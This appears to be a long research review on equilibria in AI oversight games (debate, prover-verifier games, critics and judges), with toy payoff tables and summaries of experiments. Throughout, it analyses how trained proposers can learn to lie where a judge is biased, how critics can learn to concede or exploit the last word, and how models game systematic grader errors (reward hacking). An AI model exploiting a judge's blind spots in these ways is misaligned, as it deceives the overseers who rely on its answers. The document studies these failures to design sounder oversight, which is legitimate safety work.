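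The soundness proof has to show that a good estimator exists even when neither player can work out which subclaims are true. It does this using *online gradient descent*, a procedure that responds to each new loss by taking a small step in the direction that reduces it.

The prover's policy stays fixed. The estimator starts with equal probability on all $2^q$ combinations of true and false subclaims. The procedure then searches for a test, built from queries to the prover, that distinguishes the estimator's sampled answers from the correct ones by a margin of at least δ on average. If it finds one, it shifts the estimator's probabilities slightly to reduce that margin, then searches again.

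A standard result about online gradient descent implies that the average margin by which the tests succeed must fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Tests that succeed by at least δ must therefore run out after a number of steps proportional to 1/δ². After that, the estimator's probabilities may still be wrong, but the prover can't tell in which direction well enough to profit. The finished estimator's size is bounded because it only needs to replay the tests and corrections.

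In the theorem, the estimator has to respond after the prover commits, because the tests come from one particular prover and a different prover could bring a test that the estimator has never encountered. The honest prover in the completeness proof doesn't have this problem, since its strategy works against every estimator.

The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against something close to a best response. This advice is based on the theory, but the proof doesn't show that any such schedule would succeed.

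Nobody could run the procedure in the proof, because each step compares the estimator's answers with the correct ones, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The paper acknowledges this and uses the procedure only to show that a small enough estimator exists. The procedure also has little in common with training, although both are called gradient descent. It adjusts a list of probabilities directly, whereas training adjusts the weights of a neural network using rewards from sampled debates. Researchers who have since tried to train language models on the protocol reported that it failed.

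"Small enough" is also generous, because with ten subclaims per split the factor $2^{3q}$ alone is about a billion. This is an upper bound, so a much smaller estimator might be enough, but the summary's claim that honesty is advantageous when the two players have similar computing power holds only if one ignores constants of this size.

### The error in the first preprint

The first preprint, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The definition used the estimator's *conditional* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given each possible sequence of answers to the earlier ones. An argument counted as stable if changing all of these probabilities by less than ε changed the probability of the verdict by less than ρε, where ρ was below 1.

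That definition covers only errors that are close to independent. A majority vote among a hundred subclaims looks extremely stable under it, because a small chance of error in each will almost never produce fifty-one errors at once. But a dishonest estimator can make the errors coincide. It can give the first subclaim a 1% chance of being false and declare all the others false whenever the first comes out false. Its overall probability for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, but the verdict is wrong 1% of the time, however many subclaims vote. The conditional probabilities are badly wrong after the first subclaim comes out false, but this happens so rarely that the prover seldom gets a chance to challenge them.

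The July 2026 version instead limits the overall error on each subclaim and lets the errors coincide in any way. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 for every argument that false subclaims could overturn. An error can therefore shrink as the debate goes down a level, and the new reward scheme compensates by growing with ρ. The earlier theorem required slack below ε/2n, which depends on the length of the question, and guaranteed correctness above 1 − 4ε. As a result of these changes, the slack now depends on how stable the argument is and how deep the debate goes, and the bound on correctness is slightly weaker.

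### Equilibria when computation has a cost

These theorems limit computing power by restricting which policies a player may choose. Within the allowed class, a player faces no penalty for choosing a policy that uses more computation. Economists and computer scientists have also studied games with such a penalty, and the most general treatment is *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014). In its *machine games*, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on both what the programs do and how much computation they use. Nash equilibrium is then defined in the usual way.

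In one of their examples, a single player sees a large odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. The player should work out the answer if computation is free, but decline if the computation costs more than the extra dollar. Similarly, a critic in an oversight game that is trained with a penalty on long outputs may do best with a stock objection if a thorough check adds less to its expected reward than the penalty takes away.

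Penalising computation can also remove equilibria altogether. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to choose each move with equal probability. Suppose the penalty for choosing at random is slightly larger than the penalty for playing a fixed move. Then each player would rather pick the single move that does best against its opponent, but no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) notes that an equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising carries no penalty and all the relevant probabilities are computable. Language models already sample their outputs at random, so this penalty may matter little for them, though producing arguments with exactly the right probabilities is harder than producing a random argument.

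Machine games don't solve the problem of learning either. Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know how much computation every program uses and can find the best one without using any computation themselves, but a model in training has to do that search.

Their framework can include a penalty for switching strategies. This gives a natural interpretation of approximate equilibrium, in which a player keeps its strategy because the possible gain from switching, at most α, doesn't outweigh the penalty. But large enough penalties on the alternatives can make any computable set of strategies an equilibrium. A dishonest policy where training stalled would qualify if the game included a large enough penalty for finding a better one. A developer who claims that trained models are at equilibrium therefore has to say which alternative policies and penalties the claim covers.

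## Checking a game for dishonest or empty equilibria

The theorems about debate apply to particular protocols, but a developer's game will have a different judge, extra reward terms and its own rules for taking turns. Any of these can add an equilibrium in which the proposer lies, or an empty one in which the players' messages carry no information.

Before training, the developer can make a rough check using questions with known answers and a few policies that models can follow when prompted, such as telling the truth, lying, critiquing genuinely, always objecting and always conceding. The developer runs each pairing of policies, fills in a payoff table from the judge's verdicts, and looks for equilibria as in the toy game. The check misses equilibria that involve policies nobody thought to prompt, but most common problems appear even in tables with two or three rows.

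### Ties

If the judge can't tell a true answer from a false one, the proposer has no reason to prefer the truth. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out when this happens in a formal model. Two debaters see the true state of the world, choose their answers simultaneously, and then take turns arguing. The version they study most closely is *feature debate*, in which the world is a long list of facts, each argument reveals one of them, and each debater has N arguments. Debaters can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters may have chosen the facts strategically. Each debater loses reward in proportion to the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains whatever its opponent loses.

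Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten fair coins landed heads. The answer is yes, and each debater can reveal five coins. If even one coin stays hidden, the judge's belief remains at 50%, so a debater can keep it there by revealing irrelevant facts. The table lists the first debater's reward, and the second debater's reward is the negative of that.

| | Yes (true) | 50% | No (false) |
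|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes (true)** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **50%** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **No (false)** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both debaters say 50% even though they know the answer. If the rules allow only yes or no, every remaining payoff is 0, and any combination of truth and lies is an equilibrium.

Kovařík and Carey prove that if each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on at most N, every equilibrium is truthful, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible. They also describe questions that are unfair to one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound. Each part has an even chance of being sound, and in fact all ten are. An honest debater with five arguments can vouch for five parts, which raises the judge's belief that the bridge is safe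 to only 1 in 32. The opponent just has to avoid vouching for the others. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an alarming fact that the honest debater must use one or more turns to explain away.

Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence. The judge's belief, in log-odds, is then the sum of the evidence presented. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence, the order doesn't matter, and there is exactly one equilibrium answer. But that answer is correct only if the unrevealed evidence is balanced. Suppose four facts favour yes, with strengths 3, 1, 1 and 1, and two favour no, each with strength 2. If each debater can reveal two facts, each side presents a total strength of 4 and the judge ends at 50%. The full evidence favours yes by 2, or a probability of 88%.

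A better judging rule may not exist, or may be hard to find. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) shows that a computer can quickly calculate the error of any given rule from a full description of the game. But deciding whether some rule always rewards the right side is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. For some of the paper's games, rules with very low error do exist if the right side usually has many more possible arguments than the wrong side.

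### A judge who stops listening

A judge that trains alongside the players is also a player, and it may learn to ignore the others. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a game in which a prover always argues for "yes" and a verifier, trained on correct labels, decides whether to believe it. In a simplified version of their smallest example, the correct answer is yes half the time. The prover either sends a proof whenever the answer is yes, or sends the same blank message every time. The table shows the prover's reward, which is how often the verifier says yes, followed by the verifier's reward, which is how often it is right.

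| | Accepts only proofs | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends proofs** | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| **Sends blanks** | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The game has an equilibrium in which the prover sends proofs and the verifier checks them, and another in which the prover sends blank messages and the verifier flips a coin. In the second, the verifier can't gain by reading blank messages, and the prover can't gain by sending proofs that the verifier won't read. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, and economists call the second equilibrium a *babbling equilibrium*.

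Babbling is an old problem in the theory of *cheap talk*, which studies messages that nobody can check and that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the standard cheap-talk model to test the honesty of language models. In this model, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's guess to exceed it by a fixed amount b. Babbling is always an equilibrium, in which the listener guesses ½ and has an average squared error of 1/12, while the adviser's loss is 1/12 + b². More informative equilibria may also exist.

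A game between two competing debaters can still have dishonest or empty equilibria. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) considers a judge who chooses the best possible decision rule and debaters who then play whichever equilibrium misleads the judge most. If no single piece of evidence is conclusive, the judge makes exactly as many errors as it would without a debate. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) is more hopeful. It considers a judge who hears an expert and a quack without knowing which is which, and finds an equilibrium in which the expert tells the truth. No other equilibrium, even of a more elaborate debate, is better for the judge. The two papers use different models, but much of the contrast arises because the first looks at the worst equilibrium and the second at the best. Neither paper predicts which equilibrium training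 would reach.

### Rewards that let both players gain

With zero-sum rewards, the players can't both profit from misleading the judge, but an extra reward term can change that. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones when the critic contests them, and 90% of either kind when the critic concedes. With zero-sum rewards the critic always does better by contesting, and the proposer then does better with the truth. Now suppose the developer wants shorter debates and pays each player a bonus of 0.4 whenever the critic concedes:

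| | Critic contests | Critic concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.3 / 0.5 |
| **False answer** | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.3 / 0.5 |

The critic now does best by conceding, whatever the proposer does. The proposer then earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth, so every rate of lying is part of an equilibrium, and both players earn more than in the honest equilibrium. Any bonus above 0.3 has this effect. This threshold is the most that contesting can add to the critic's reward, so if the judge is weak and responds little to good critiques, even a small bonus can have the same effect.

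Rewarding debaters for caring about the truth does not determine which equilibrium they reach either. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debaters who may care about the truth, and often finds many equilibria for the same settings. Which equilibria exist depends heavily on the debate's length and how often the debaters make errors. To get definite predictions, the paper assumes a planner who steers the debaters to the most truthful equilibrium. Training has no such planner, so those predictions are a best case.

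### Which player commits first

Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of their game, which differ in when the verifier and the prover choose their policies and when they learn the question. They ask whether reaching an equilibrium guarantees a reliable protocol, in which the verifier accepts every true claim if the prover argues well and never accepts a false one.

| Order | Reliable at equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
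|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | – |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | – |
| Both together, then question | Not always | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | The prover hides all information |
| Any order in which the verifier chooses after seeing the question (four versions) | No | The verifier states the answer without checking anything |

The prover has a reason to hide information because the game uses a logarithmic loss, under which the prover loses log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) when the verifier gives "yes" a probability of p. If the prover commits first to sending blanks, a verifier that responds optimally gives "yes" a probability of 1/2, so the prover loses 1 bit per question. If it commits to sending proofs, it loses nothing when the answer is yes and an infinite amount when the answer is no. The two policies would tie if the prover's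 reward were simply the probability of a yes, as in the table of proofs and blanks, because the verifier says yes half the time on average under both.

A verifier that makes many passes over a small set of labelled questions can memorise the answers, a failure similar to the one in the last row of the table. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains the verifier and its opponents on separate halves of the data, which should limit the effect of memorisation.

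For a slightly larger version of the example, Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the good equilibrium if the prover starts with some chance of sending each permitted message. The result also requires that the verifier learn much faster than the prover and that the rules forbid sending a proof when the answer is no. If the prover's updates take into account how the verifier will respond, the prover's gradient reverses and it ends up sending only blanks.

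They also trained small neural networks on images that contained one plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could see only part of each image, so the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier rejected all false claims in the first test and 99% in the second, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper labels these figures specificity in its captions and precision in its column headings. Specificity fits, whereas a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of 0.) These figures come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint where the verifier performed best, and its performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment shows that training can reach a good protocol,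 but not that it does so reliably.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that these guarantees require the existence of a verifier that never accepts a false claim. They call a protocol *valid* if it meets a weaker condition, that the verifier accepts every true claim with a higher probability than any false one. They argue that an equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game need not be valid even in this sense. Part of their worked example is wrong, because the prover has a better reply than the one listed at the supposed equilibrium, but a simpler case shows the problem with judging a verifier by its average reward. Suppose one verifier is right on 99% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while another is right 60% of the time on every question. The first has a higher average reward even though only the second is valid.

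Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score both players on the worst question of each kind instead of the average one. They prove that a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The approximation is loose. If the best protocol wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones, the theorem allows the prover a slack of 0.9, so a valid protocol can be much worse than the best one. Repeating a valid protocol and counting the verdicts can reduce its errors.

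In the larger experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince GPT-4o mini that Python programs were correct. The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The training procedure used neither the worst-case objective nor a method for finding Stackelberg equilibria, so this gain is not evidence that the models reached the equilibrium in the theorem. The verifier trained alone and the one trained on debate also drifted towards rejecting too many programs. Training kept only the transcripts with correct verdicts, which reinforced an initial tendency to reject. Replacing a shrinking share of the verdicts with the true labels greatly reduced the drift.

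Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating the follower more often than the leader. When the verifier leads, this means updating the prover more often, which Hammond and Adam-Day also recommend. But in their simplest experiment, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for each prover update, because this helped to stop the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. The schedule that suits the desired equilibrium may therefore make the empty one more likely. A judge with fixed weights avoids this conflict, since it has in effect committed before everyone else.

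### The last word

The order of speaking within a debate also matters, because in feature debate the second speaker can never do worse than the first. Suppose optimal play lets the second speaker move the judge's final belief to either 0.2 or 0.8. Every answer between those numbers is then optimal. If the debaters answer 0.2 and 0.8, the second speaker gains 0.6, regardless of the truth. Choosing the order at random makes this fair, but the two answers then tie on average.

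Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the speakers. If the swap makes a large difference to their rewards, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. A small difference doesn't show that the debate favours the truth, because the order makes no difference in the examples with the coins and the bridge, and the equilibrium answers are still wrong.

With real judges, either speaker can have the advantage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work had found a bias towards the second speaker. Critics have also learned in training to exploit having the last word. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of speaking order for the judge it plans to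 use. Averaging over both orders may not help much, since *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that this slightly reduced the variance in accuracy but did not significantly change the mean.

### Local equilibria

In a *local* equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its weights slightly, but one might still gain by changing them a lot. Buhl and colleagues therefore divide the claim that training reached an approximate global equilibrium into three parts: such an equilibrium exists for models of feasible size, training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. Hammond and Adam-Day's training method is guaranteed only to converge to a local equilibrium, and only if it starts near one.

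Suppose the critic and the judge stay fixed, and the proposer's argument has four steps, each either genuine or a bluff. The judge accepts the argument 50% of the time if every step is a bluff. One genuine step makes the gaps more obvious and lowers the acceptance rate to 40%, and two lower it to 30%. Three genuine steps raise it to 60%, and four raise it to 90%. A proposer that always bluffs would gain 0.4 in reward by switching to a fully genuine argument, but it would lose reward by making only one step genuine.

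If a single weight sets the probability r that each step is genuine, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{dR}{dr} = 4\,(0.4P - 0.1), \qquad P = 3r^2 - 2r^3,$$

where P is the probability that at least two of any three steps are genuine. The slope is negative until r reaches about 0.33 and positive after that. Training therefore leads to pure bluffing from any starting point below 0.33 and to a fully genuine argument from any point above it. A payoff table with only the two extreme policies would show that honesty wins easily, and would miss the trap.

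Even the expected reward at the start of training may not predict the outcome. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a single model that has to say whether a program is correct. The model can bluff by answering "correct", or answer "buggy" and try to give an input that makes the program fail. Two reward schemes that started with the same expected reward led to opposite results. One rewarded a "buggy" answer only if the counterexample worked, and the model got better at finding counterexamples. The other gave out rewards by lottery, and the model did not improve.

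### Design choices and their costs

Longer debates can remove some ties by giving an honest player room to present the whole case, but they take more of the judge's time. The developer can also offer the proposer a small fixed reward for abstaining and have the judge reject any unresolved answer. Abstaining then earns more than lying on questions the judge can't resolve. However, the proposer also withholds correct answers it can't defend, and if the reward is too high, it abstains on questions it could have won.

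Freezing the judge prevents it from learning to ignore the players, but gives them a fixed set of errors to exploit. A judge that keeps learning needs evidence that the players can't forge and correct labels, which are scarce for the questions where oversight is hardest. Pretraining the prover to solve the task also helps, because its first messages are then more likely to be informative. But Anil and colleagues found that too much pretraining made the results worse. Some designs add a "sneaky" player that is rewarded for misleading the judge. In a simplified game that *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) solves exactly, the sneaky player is central to how demanding the judge becomes. However, as Hammond and Adam-Day warn about prover-verifier training in general, rewarding a powerful model for misleading a weaker one could also make it better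 at manipulating people.

The developer can keep a debate zero-sum by replacing bonuses and penalties with fixed rules, such as a word limit, or by transferring reward from one player to the other. A word limit may cut off an honest argument. A transfer still changes each player's incentives, so the developer needs to check the payoff table again. Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of speaking second but leave the final statements unanswered.

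No change to the rules reliably removes local equilibria, because they also depend on the model's weights. The developer can train from several starting points, including a model that already argues honestly, and compare the rewards the trained models earn against the same opponents. This multiplies the compute needed for training. If the model that started honest earns a higher reward, the other runs had not reached a global equilibrium. Equal rewards don't rule out a better strategy that every run missed.

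## How a judge's systematic errors move the equilibrium

A judge's errors harm an oversight game if the players can influence when the judge errs. The errors then become part of the payoffs, and the players earn more by exploiting them, so even rare errors can ruin the game. If the players can't influence when the judge errs, the errors are noise that averages out over many debates, and the judge can be wrong often without harming the game.

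### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders that reward language models. They call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a *systematic* error also depends on another feature of the reply, such as its format or a keyword, which a model can learn to include or avoid.

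Random errors don't move the equilibrium of the toy game. Suppose a faulty connection randomly flips 20% of the judge's verdicts. An acceptance rate of x then becomes 0.2 + 0.6x, so the rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.74, 0.56, 0.32 and 0.50. Every comparison between policies has the same result as before, so a truthful proposer with a critic who always objects is still the only equilibrium. But the advantage of truth against that critic shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so detecting it takes nearly three times as many debates.

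Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for a single model trained by policy gradient. Let J be the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If p is the share of wrong answers, their model predicts that it changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. Only J can be negative, so its sign alone decides whether training removes wrong answers or spreads them. When they trained a small model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

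In practice, random errors can worsen the final model as well as slow its training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. In another experiment in the survey, the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a different error that occurred only half of the time, because exploiting it earned too little reward. Kenton and colleagues note that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, which creates many opportunities for judge hacking in large training runs. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing,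 Not More Correct* that models trained on their own judgements have the same problem, because a model does not reliably judge whether an answer it is shown is correct.

These experiments had no critic, so J depended only on the grader and the model's answers. In an oversight game, the critic can change J by choosing how to argue. In the toy game, J is 0.7 if the critic gives genuine critiques and 0.1 if it always objects.

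### The toy game with a biased judge

So far the judge has accepted 60% of true answers when the critic always objects. Replace that number with a variable, a, and leave the other three alone:

| | Genuine critique (G) | Always objects (S) |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer (T)** | 0.9 / 0.1 | a / 1 − a |
| **False answer (F)** | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

When a is low, spurious critiques easily turn the judge against a correct answer, perhaps because correct answers contain more technical detail to quibble with.

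If a is above 0.5, T earns the proposer more than F against either critic, so the proposer is always truthful. If a is below 0.5, one player can always earn more by switching, whichever fixed policies the two are using. Against S, the proposer earns more by lying. Once it lies, the critic earns more with G. The proposer then returns to the truth, and the critic returns to S. Gradient training may cycle through these policies instead of converging.

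The only equilibrium is therefore a mixture. Let t be the share of questions on which the proposer is truthful. The critic will mix G and S only if both leave the proposer with the same reward:

$$0.9t + 0.2(1-t) = at + 0.5(1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{0.3}{1.2-a}.$$

Likewise, the proposer mixes T and F only if both give it the same payoff, which requires the critic to give genuine critiques on a share (0.5 − a)/(1.2 − a) of questions. With a = 0.4, the proposer is truthful 37.5% of the time, the critic gives genuine critiques 12.5% of the time, and the value of the game is 0.4625.

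| a | Truthful answers | Genuine critiques | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0.800 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.51 | 100% | 0% | 0.510 |
| 0.49 | 42% | 1% | 0.496 |
| 0.40 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.4625 |
| 0.20 | 30% | 30% | 0.410 |

Lowering a from 0.80 to 0.51 makes the judge reject more than twice as many true answers, but the proposer still never lies. Lowering a further to 0.49 cuts the share of truthful answers from 100% to 42%. As a approaches 0.5 from below, this share approaches 3/7, or about 43%. When a is 0.5, any share from 3/7 to 100% can occur in equilibrium. The proposer's reward hardly changes when the share drops, so a developer who watches only the reward would miss the drop.

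Whether the honest equilibrium survives therefore depends on the *margin*, which is how much more often the judge accepts the truth than a falsehood when the critic argues in the way that works best against a truthful proposer. The judge's overall error rate can't show this. Here the margin is a − 0.5. A bias that raises the judge's acceptance rate equally for true and false answers doesn't change the margin. A bias of a few percentage points against true answers leaves the honest equilibrium in place if the margin is 0.3 but destroys it if the margin is 0.01.

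Below the threshold, an accepted answer is also no more likely to be true than a rejected one. With a = 0.4, the judge accepts 46.25% of both true and false answers. The two rates must be equal in a mixed equilibrium, because otherwise the proposer would give only the kind of answer that earns more. The critic's mixture makes them equal, which brings J to zero.

An average margin can hide a problem on some questions. Suppose a is 0.65 on nine topics in ten and 0.4 on the tenth. The average is 0.625, which looks safe. But if the players can tell the topics apart, each topic is a separate game, and the proposer lies on 62.5% of questions on the tenth topic. About 6% of all its answers are then false, all of them on the topic the judge understands least.

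### More optimisation against a fixed judge

A 2026 extension of the pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues measured how the effect of a judge's errors grows as the players get better at finding them. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of an image's 36 cells. In the version without a critic, a single adviser named a class and picked all four cells. In the debate version, a proposer named a class and took turns picking cells with a critic that tried to lower the judge's confidence in that class.

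The researchers controlled how hard the players optimised with *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the available moves by how well they would work, then picks one at random from the top of the list. A player that picks from the whole list moves at random, and one that picks only the first entry optimises fully. The players calculated their moves rather than learning them, so the experiment shows good play against this judge without the complications of training.

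The researchers first trained the judge on randomly chosen cells and then froze it. On a set of handwritten digits with the simplest statistical clues removed, the lone adviser named the right class on 94.7% of images when it picked cells at random and on 72.0% when it optimised fully. It had found unusual combinations of cells that made the judge confident in the wrong digit. When a critic chose half of the cells, accuracy under full optimisation was 93.0%. Across six sets of images, the adviser's accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 percentage points, while the debaters' accuracy ranged from 4 points below the level for random play to 2 points above it.

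The critic therefore preserved the judge's good verdicts but did little to improve them. With each method at its best level of optimisation, debate was ahead by less than 3 points on every set, so a developer could have got most of debate's benefit by optimising less. Optimising less worked because random cells usually point to the right class. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, so weak optimisation may be of little use in a debate about a text.

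In a second set of runs, the judge kept learning from the cells the current players chose, with the true labels as feedback, and it could also see the class the proposer had named. The critic's advantage then disappeared. On images of clothing, again with the simplest clues removed, the lone adviser was right 75.5% of the time, and debaters with two turns were right 75.4% to 76.2%, depending on the scoring rule. With the frozen judge and full optimisation, the figures had been 50.6% and 73.3%. The two sets of runs differ in other ways, including how thoroughly the players searched for good moves, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the improvement. Still, the critic had mostly helped by protecting against errors that a retrained judge no longer made.

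### Whether a critic helps the judge or replaces it

In the image experiment, the players chose evidence but could not argue about it. When Elasky and colleagues let judges read a critic's arguments, some judges did less checking of their own. In one of the two pairings where the critic made no difference, the researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts by the judge, gpt-oss-20B. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the verdicts reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%.

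A stronger judge gains less from a critic. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as large as the debaters, the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points on a score that averages performance on right and wrong answers. The new judge's verdicts after a debate were about as good as the original's, but it was much better at assessing the proposer's side alone.

These tests mostly concern the left-hand column of the toy game. The critic was free to agree or disagree, got no reward for rejecting an answer, and usually erred by approving bad answers. On the pairings where the critic helped, the judge's score ended within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was largely adopting the critic's opinion. That is useful while the critic is genuine, but a judge who follows a critic so closely may also follow spurious objections once training rewards them, which would make its value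 of a low. A developer has to measure this separately, by prompting or training a critic to object to correct answers.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one, so the judge's accuracy is also the probability that the true side wins. A debater who could choose its side would choose the truth if that probability were above 50% and the falsehood if it were below.

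People were 57.6% accurate after a debate, which puts their average margin on the right side of this threshold, though roughly half of them had started with a false belief about the topic. Some weaker models ended on the wrong side or close to it. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, picked the true statement 72.3% of the time before the debate and 47.5% afterwards, so the debate eliminated the true statement's initial advantage.

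The researchers also told some judge models to start with a particular belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with a false belief, it picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. When it started with a correct one, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate reinforced whatever this judge already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy after starting with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the false side still won about four debates in five, so a debater trained against this judge would still have a clear reason to lie.

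The instructions may exaggerate the effect, because they told the models both to adopt a perspective and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. But real judges will hold some false beliefs without being told to, and a developer may not know which ones. The debaters did not know what the judge believed, but players in training could infer a fixed judge's beliefs from its verdicts.

### Remedies and their limits

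In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats debate as a shortcut through a very large computation that consults people at many points. In a related comment, Irving describes two ways this could fail. The full computation might give an unsafe result because the people it consults are biased, or training might fail to find the behaviour the computation recommends. Better training can fix only the second problem. In the toy game with a = 0.4, even training that converged perfectly would produce a proposer that lies on 62.5% of questions.

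The most direct remedy is to retrain the judge on debates between the current players, since those debates contain the errors the players have learned to exploit. This requires correct labels, and many of them if the margin is small. To estimate a margin with a standard error of 0.01, a developer needs about 5,000 labelled true answers and 5,000 labelled false ones for each kind of question the players can tell apart. The players will also start learning to exploit the new judge's errors as soon as it replaces the old one.

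The training objective also matters. In a variant of the image experiment, the judges learned to say whether the proposer's class was correct instead of naming the class. The judges' training loss fell steadily, but for ten of the thirteen judges, the proposer ended up naming the right class only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. A possible explanation is that when only 10% of claims are true, a judge can be right about 90% of the time by calling every claim false.

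If the developer knows where people tend to err, it can bar the players from relying on claims of that kind. But an honest proposer may need some of those claims, and the players can exploit unlisted errors instead. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for when the developer doesn't know where the errors are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and it lets the critic choose any set of questions up to that size and replace the human answers with its own. If the players have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

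The size of the set depends on which questions you count. Suppose ε is 1% and people are wrong on 10,000 of the million questions they might normally encounter. Trained debaters could steer most debates towards those 10,000, and the judge would be wrong most of the time even though the assumption about people was correct. Irving points out that a developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but would still have to assume how often people get them right.

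The rule may also be too strict, because the critic chooses its set after it hears the main question. If the safety of a bridge depends on how people read three inspection reports, the critic can overrule all three readings using almost none of its allowance, and the proposer loses even though the bridge is safe. Wei Dai raised a similar objection in a comment on the proposal, and asked how to set ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time can produce better answers to compare against, or that a developer could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. He acknowledged that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε near the largest value that keeps the system useful, which may be smaller than the judge's errors require. He also has not shown that the rule works for players with limited computing power.

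Extra rounds help only if they benefit true answers more than false ones. With a = 0.4, a rebuttal that raises the acceptance of true answers to 0.55 restores the honest equilibrium, but not if it also raises the acceptance of false answers to 0.6. The evidence so far is discouraging. Elasky and colleagues found that, on the pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases, though they did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training. In the image experiment with retrained judges that saw the proposer's class, four-turn debates were less accurate than two-turn debates. Word limits restrict both spurious objections and the honest reply.

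A panel of judges reduces random error, but voting can strengthen a bias that its members share. If seven judges vote independently and each accepts a true answer against a spurious critic 40% of the time, the majority accepts it only 29% of the time. The panel still accepts false answers 50% of the time, so the margin falls from −0.10 to −0.21. The panel is also better at recognising genuine critiques, which roughly offsets the lower margin, so the proposer is truthful about 40% of the time, compared with 37.5% under a single judge. Real judges are less independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

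A judging panel's diversity seems to matter more than its size. Carro and colleagues let panels of seven judges discuss a debate after reading it. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models with different assigned personas, but fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, when all seven were copies of one model. Increasing panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

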